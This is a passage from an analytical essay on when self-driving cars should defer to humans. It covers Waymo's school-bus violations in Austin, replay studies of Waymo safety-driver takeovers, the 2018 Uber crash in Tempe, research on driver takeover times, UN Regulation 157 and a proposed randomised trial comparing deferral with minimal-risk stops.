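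Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the schools were closed for part of that time. Early in 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Human drivers also break this rule, as the drivers of five other vehicles did when they passed the bus on 12 January.

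### Better questions and a second reviewer

Waymo could start by splitting the question, so that an agent says separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether any red light is flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as an option each time. The screen could show a close-up of the bus and replay the last few seconds, which would make a strobing light harder to miss. Waymo could also require the agent to mark the retracted stop arm on the image before answering that it isn't out. This would take longer, but a car that has stopped for a bus can wait a few more seconds.

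Even a reliable agent's "no" deserves less weight than one might expect. Suppose the car estimates a probability p that the signals are on, and an agent answers wrongly with probability e. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, the probability that the signals are on after one "no" is pe / (pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

chance that the signals are on = p · e / (p · e + (1 − p) · (1 − e))

The table uses an error rate of 2%, which is an invented figure.

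| Car's own estimate that the signals are on | After one "no" | After two independent "no"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

If wrongly passing a bus counts as 100 units of harm and a needless wait as 1, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about 1%. One "no" doesn't bring the chance that low in any row of the table, but two do in every row except the last.

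A second reviewer would therefore help a lot if the two people make independent mistakes, but their mistakes may not be independent if they watch the same video with the same car blocking the view. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the 0.8% in the third row becomes about 16%, which is far too high to drive on. Showing the second reviewer a different camera or a later stretch of video would help keep the reviews independent. To save staff time, Waymo could send only the "no" answers to a second person.

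### Making it harder to release the car than to hold it

A wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" wastes a minute, so the car should treat the two answers differently. An asymmetric rule might work as follows.

- A single "yes" keeps the car where it is.
- A "no" releases the car only if its own sensors have also detected no flashing light or extended stop arm for several seconds.
- If the agent and the sensors disagree, the car stays until the bus moves. After a few minutes, a senior agent reviews the recording.

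This rule would have held the car on 12 January if its sensors had detected the lights or the stop arms at all, but it wouldn't help if the sensors and the agent both missed them. It goes further than the check in German law, because an extended stop arm is reason enough to stay even if the road looks empty. The same rule could apply to the software's own reasons for leaving, such as the mistaken concern about blocking a priority vehicle.

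The rule works because waiting for a stopped school bus does little harm and is usually brief. Requiring a second confirmation for every crossing at San Francisco's dark junctions would have made the queue of requests even longer.

Better perception would reduce the need to ask a human. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on buses' light patterns (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses.

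The Austin district asked Waymo for a simpler measure, a pause in service while children were travelling to and from school. This would have reduced the violations whether an agent or the software was at fault, though passengers would have had no Waymo service at those times. Waymo refused. It was more cautious with a different fault in November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that California banned the cars from its freeways, and that Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide until it had a fix.

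## Whether human takeover prevents crashes: road, simulator and replay studies

The wrong answer in Austin shows that a human can make a car's behaviour worse, but not whether people prevent more crashes than they cause. Studies of drivers in the seat provide better evidence on that question. Some of these drivers watch the road constantly and step in when they see a problem, while others read or watch a film until the car calls them. Judging a deferral rule requires evidence about people who are called, but the clearest evidence of prevented crashes comes from people who were already watching.

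### Replaying the interventions of test drivers

When a test driver takes over and there is no crash, nobody can see whether the car would have crashed on its own. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) estimated this by simulating what the car would have done without each takeover. Their data covered 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles without an operator from January 2019 to September 2020.

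The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, and the simulations produced another 27 that the operators had prevented. In two of the real contacts, the operator had taken over beforehand and made the impact milder. The team counted these two as simulated contacts, using their worse simulated outcomes, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
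|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |

One of the actual contacts involved a car without an operator. If the simulations are right, the other cars would have had 46 contacts without their operators, who prevented 27 of them (59%). The operators also prevented or softened five of the seven contacts severe enough to set off an airbag.

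In all of the airbag cases, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. Two of the simulated cases resemble the van scene, because a vehicle pulled out from a place the Waymo car couldn't see. In one of these, the software had too little time to slow down much. An attentive human can therefore help in the kind of scene where several plans agree but are all wrong.

Few takeovers prevented a contact. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If that figure applies to these miles, there were at least 29,000 disengagements. Operators prevented one contact for every 226,000 miles they monitored. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 9,000 hours of monitoring, or more than four years of full-time work.

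### How the replay depends on modelled behaviour

The simulation has four steps.

1. It starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of takeover, and runs the software version that the car was using.
2. It compares the car's simulated path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the two never overlap, the team counts no contact.
3. If they overlap, the team replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
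4. If the two still collide, the team estimates the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted to what the car did. For example, an operator might see that a pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, and take over to stop the car from slowing, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows and the driver behind keeps to the recorded speed, the simulation shows a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

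The result can depend on a fraction of a second in the following driver's reaction time. Suppose the Waymo car brakes to a halt from 15 metres a second, and a car 15 metres behind it, travelling at the same speed, brakes equally hard. The following driver covers 15 metres for each second before braking, so a reaction time of 0.9 seconds avoids contact, but with 1.1 seconds the cars collide at about 3.5 metres a second. Waymo's model produces a single response to each situation, so it counts either one contact or none.

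Schwall and colleagues sometimes assumed that the other driver would not react at all. In one case, a car drove towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road late at night, and they assumed its driver was too impaired or tired to react. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If that driver had braked or swerved, the crash would have been milder or avoided even without the operator's takeover.

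The estimate of 27 prevented contacts could be too high or too low. If each simulated contact had only a 70% chance of happening, the operators prevented about 19. But the model can also miss contacts, because some real drivers would have reacted more slowly than the simulated ones. If each of the 29,000 disengagements without a simulated contact had a 0.1% chance of ending in one, the operators prevented another 29. Schwall and colleagues mention a probabilistic model, which would give a range, as a possible improvement. Waymo's models are proprietary, so outsiders can't run the replays with different assumptions.

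The study also doesn't report separately whether any takeover caused a contact that the software would have avoided. Calculating the net number of contacts that takeovers prevented would require subtracting any such cases.

Waymo's operators were not typical drivers either. The company chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. They did not have to navigate or steer, so they could give their full attention to watching. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, and warn against applying the result to the general population.

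### The Tempe crash

Uber's test programme relied on the same kind of safeguard, which failed on 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline combines NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

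| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian or predicts her path |
| 1.2 s | The software identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up from the area where she had put her phone |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car had approached at 45 mph, or 20 metres a second, which puts it about 113 metres away when the software first detected her. If an attentive driver had seen her at the same moment, taken 1.5 seconds to react and braked hard at 7 m/s², the car would have stopped after 59 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

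By the time the software recognised the danger, it was too late to stop, but full braking would have made the impact much slower. From 45 mph and 24 metres away, the same braking would slow a car to about 18 mph. Uber had designed the system not to brake in such an emergency and to rely on the operator, who wasn't looking and had no time left to respond. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

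The NTSB found the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one, according to Streetsblog (2019). After the crash, it went back to two and enabled automatic emergency stops.

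One crash can't show how often operators are inattentive, and it doesn't contradict Waymo's result. A driver who would prevent 60% of crashes by watching all the time would prevent only 30% by watching half the time. It is hard to keep watching through the long uneventful hours between useful interventions, so a company has to monitor whether its operators are paying attention.

A takeover can end in a crash even when the driver is attentive. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor. In one, a driver took control to avoid a head-on collision and the car hit something else, apparently the parked car mentioned by Smart Cities Dive. That takeover probably reduced the harm, but it would be a failure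 by a simple count of crashes.

### How quickly drivers respond to a request

Some cars drive themselves in certain conditions and let the driver do other things until they issue a takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the request, or from when the hazard appeared if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

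The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

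The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The estimated effect of a handheld device also depends on how the data are analyzed. A handheld device added only 0.56 seconds to a typical takeover in a statistical model that controlled for other differences between experiments.

Drivers take longer when they have more time partly because they don't need to hurry, and they may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign of an emergency, and some studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered too hard. Drivers were also one second faster on their second attempt. Because many experiments tested each participant repeatedly, they may underestimate takeover times on the road, where a driver might go months without a request.

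For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. In one experiment, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 5% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds and just under 1% more than 10. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't support conclusions about how likely a crash is.

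Almost all of the experiments took place in driving simulators, but *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 people on public roads. Each person received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes of automated driving. All 30 drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds. In 38% of cases the driver was already looking at the road ahead when the request came. In 72% the driver looked at the instrument display before putting hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal.

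These results show that people can respond to a request in ordinary traffic. But six minutes is hardly enough time to become bored or fall asleep, and the drivers faced no staged hazard. The sample was also small. Even if all 30 people responded in time, the failure rate among drivers in general could still be almost one in ten.

### Hands on the wheel and awareness of the road

A driver can take hold of the wheel before understanding what is happening. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed these two steps separately on a test track with 48 Volvo employees. A hidden driver in the back seat drove the cars that seemed to drive themselves. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a stationary balloon car about three seconds ahead. Some participants got a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and others got one 18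 seconds before. A comparison group used adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car in front, and steered for themselves.

| Average time after the request | 9-second warning | 18-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First glance at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
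| Eyes stay on the road | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

With the shorter warning, drivers' eyes settled on the road three seconds after their hands reached the wheel. The longer warning gave drivers twice as much time, but they didn't put their hands on the wheel any sooner. Three drivers took unusually long to switch off the automation. Two had trouble pressing the buttons properly, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook.

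Nobody hit the balloon car, which for the 33 people who got a request is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9%. Drivers swerved harder with the 9-second warning than with the 18-second warning, with a peak sideways acceleration about 1.6 times as high. Drivers with cruise control were in between. According to the abstract, an early request also led to earlier braking, but the counts in the results suggest the opposite.

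In an earlier study of nearly the same scenario, about a third of the drivers crashed. They had spent 30 minutes supervising an assistance system that worked almost perfectly. The system gave no warning, and some drivers said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The comparison is between two separate studies, but it suggests that ordinary drivers do better when the car gives them a clear, early warning to take over than when they have to notice the danger themselves.

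Even a steady gaze doesn't prove that a driver understands the scene. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes where a driver looks from whether they understand the situation, want to step in and could handle the car. In her example, a car approaching roadworks prompts the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready", which could mean that they have understood which lane is closed or only that they want to cooperate. A driver behind the double-parked van might have both hands on the wheel and still not have thought of an oncoming car.

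### How much warning a driver needs

Researchers call the time from the request until the car reaches the problem the time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and describe the budget as a sum:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left to assess the scene and carry out a manoeuvre. The compared studies recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover accounts for 2.65 seconds and the buffer for 6.00, so a budget that covers only the takeover would leave out most of the time a driver needs.

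One of these studies tested four budgets at 60 km/h. The last column subtracts the takeover time from the budget.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Most of the extra time goes into the buffer, and the study recommended 15 seconds. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but one of the best-known found that drivers still had little awareness of the situation by then. Another study found that a buffer of at least 4 seconds was needed to keep collisions below its chosen limit.

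Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then gradually get worse. Very early requests can seem like false alarms, and drivers may ignore them. The hypothesized curve hasn't been fitted to data. It covers comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety itself to stay high after the peak. They suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget, since a driver holding a phone needs an earlier request than one watching the road.

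These times are a serious problem for a deferral rule in a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels 120 metres during a 2.65-second takeover and a 6-second buffer. As with remote assistance, a planner that looks only four seconds ahead would request help too late, and the SRP monitor's average warning time of about a second would run out before the driver's hands reached the wheel. The car has to slow down before or while it requests a takeover, or look much further ahead for scenes where its plans may diverge.

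### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international rule on automated lane keeping, includes a fallback for drivers who don't respond. In automated lane keeping, the car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021, and 57 parties have joined it, according to the United Nations (2020). An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

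When the car needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It suspends any film or other entertainment on the built-in displays and keeps driving. The driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimal-risk stop. According to the summary published by MarkLines, the car must be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond appropriately. It must also handle all situations, including failures, while the system is active.

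Ten seconds fits the evidence fairly well. Everyone in the real-traffic study switched off the automation within that time, and it exceeds the average time budget of 8.65 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues compared. It leaves less margin for understanding the road, since test-track drivers given the longer warning took 9.3 seconds on average before their eyes stayed on the road. Suspending the built-in displays also doesn't stop a driver from using a phone.

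A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If the problem is a crossing vehicle two seconds away, a transition demand won't help, and the car has to brake or steer by itself. The rule suits foreseeable problems, such as the end of a mapped road. It also depends less on the human than SafePath does, because the car still has a way to reach safety if nobody takes over.

The stop is safer if the car can change lanes and reach the shoulder, so whether the driver's takeover improves safety depends partly on where the car would otherwise have stopped. The regulation also can't prevent a driver from taking over within three seconds and steering into a vehicle they haven't seen.

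### Why fleet crash rates don't isolate deferral

Crash rates from whole fleets avoid the artificial conditions of a simulator, but they measure the combined effect of everything an operator does. Early driverless fleets also drove too few miles to give a useful rate. Waymo's 2020 data cover 65,000 driverless miles and contain one crash, in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one crash per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million. Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026, which is 65,000 miles about every three hours, so the number of miles is no longer the main obstacle.

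A fair comparison with human drivers has to cover the same kinds of road, weather and crash. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Police records leave out most such events. According to a federal estimate from 2010, 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. The self-driving cars drove only on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and those without an operator did not drive in heavy rain or dust storms.

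Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show how remote staff affected the crash rate. Suppose a driverless fleet has 2 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 5 on the same roads. Without remote assistance, the fleet might have had 3, in which case the staff prevented one crash per million miles. It might also have had 1.5, in which case the staff's mistakes and the time spent waiting for them added half a crash. The comparison with human drivers would be the same in both cases. Waymo regularly reports lower injury-crash rates than human drivers, which is evidence for the safety of its service as a whole but doesn't show that its deferrals to remote staff prevent crashes.

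Crash reports for cars with a monitor on board have a different bias. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, but those reports leave out the crashes that a monitor prevented. Companies also tend to use monitors while their software is still immature. For example, a new system might have 10 crashes per million miles without monitors and 4 with them, while a mature system without monitors might have 2. The raw figures would make the monitored cars look twice as dangerous, although the monitors prevented 6 of every 10 crashes.

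Crashes under remote driving are even harder to interpret. Tesla's remote operators drive only as a last resort and at low speed, so they take over in unusually difficult situations and cover very few miles. Comparing their crashes per mile with those of the self-driving software would not account for the difficulty or the low mileage. A scrape against a gatepost might also be a good result if the car would otherwise have blocked an ambulance.

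Replays like Waymo's are useful because they compare two outcomes for the same scene. But Waymo's operators chose when to intervene, whereas a deferral rule determines when operators take over.

### A trial of deferral against stopping

The most informative comparison would start when the car's rule calls for a human. In a random half of these scenes, the car would ask a human for help. In the other half, it would make a minimal-risk stop, then continue by itself if the scene cleared. Randomisation is essential because if the company chose when to ask, people would get the easier or harder scenes. The two groups would need the same mix of scene types, speeds and places, so researchers should randomise separately within each type, such as double-parked vans or dark traffic signals.

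A simulator or test track would be a sensible place to begin. Researchers could hide an oncoming car behind the van in a known share of scenes, which nobody should do to unsuspecting drivers on a public road. They could also add a third group in which the planner follows its own best plan. They would then have error rates for the human and the planner in the same scenes, both of which the cost rule for asking requires. Waymo states in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor real driving alone can show that a car is ready. That applies here too, because participants in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt.

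The road trial should include only scenes where both asking and stopping are acceptable. It should test drivers in the seat, remote assistants and remote drivers in separate experiments. The analysis should keep every scene in its original group, even if the human never answers or the scene clears before they do, because leaving out failed requests would make asking look safer than it is. Feng likewise calls for comparisons that include silence, misunderstanding and premature takeover, and for records of when the car withheld a spoken message.

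Researchers would follow each scene for perhaps ten minutes and record:

- **Crashes and near misses of the car itself**, including those after it starts moving again.
- **Secondary crashes**, such as one driver hitting another while trying to get around the stopped car.
- **Delay**, for passengers, other traffic, public transport and emergency vehicles.
- **The human's answer**, how long it took and whether it was correct according to information that became available later.

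It is important to check for secondary crashes because the car may have no damage and no record of them. They could happen in either group, since a car waiting for an answer is also stopped in the road. The researchers should report delay separately from crashes. Otherwise, a human who saves a lot of time but prevents no crashes could appear to have made the cars safer.

Randomising individual requests would miss the effect of queueing, because each request delays the answers to others. During an event like the San Francisco blackout, cars that request help would also block cars that don't. The trial should therefore assign whole districts or shifts to one policy at a time, and include periods of heavy demand. Each scene would then provide less information, so the trial would need more scenes.

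Suppose one minimal-risk stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, and asking a human halves that risk. Detecting the difference with the usual 80% power would take about 470,000 scenes in each group, before allowing for the assignment by district. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met one suitable scene a day, the trial would take seven months. Counting near misses instead would shorten it to three weeks if they are ten times as common as crashes. A large operator could run the trial on its existing fleet, but a research group with a few test cars could not.
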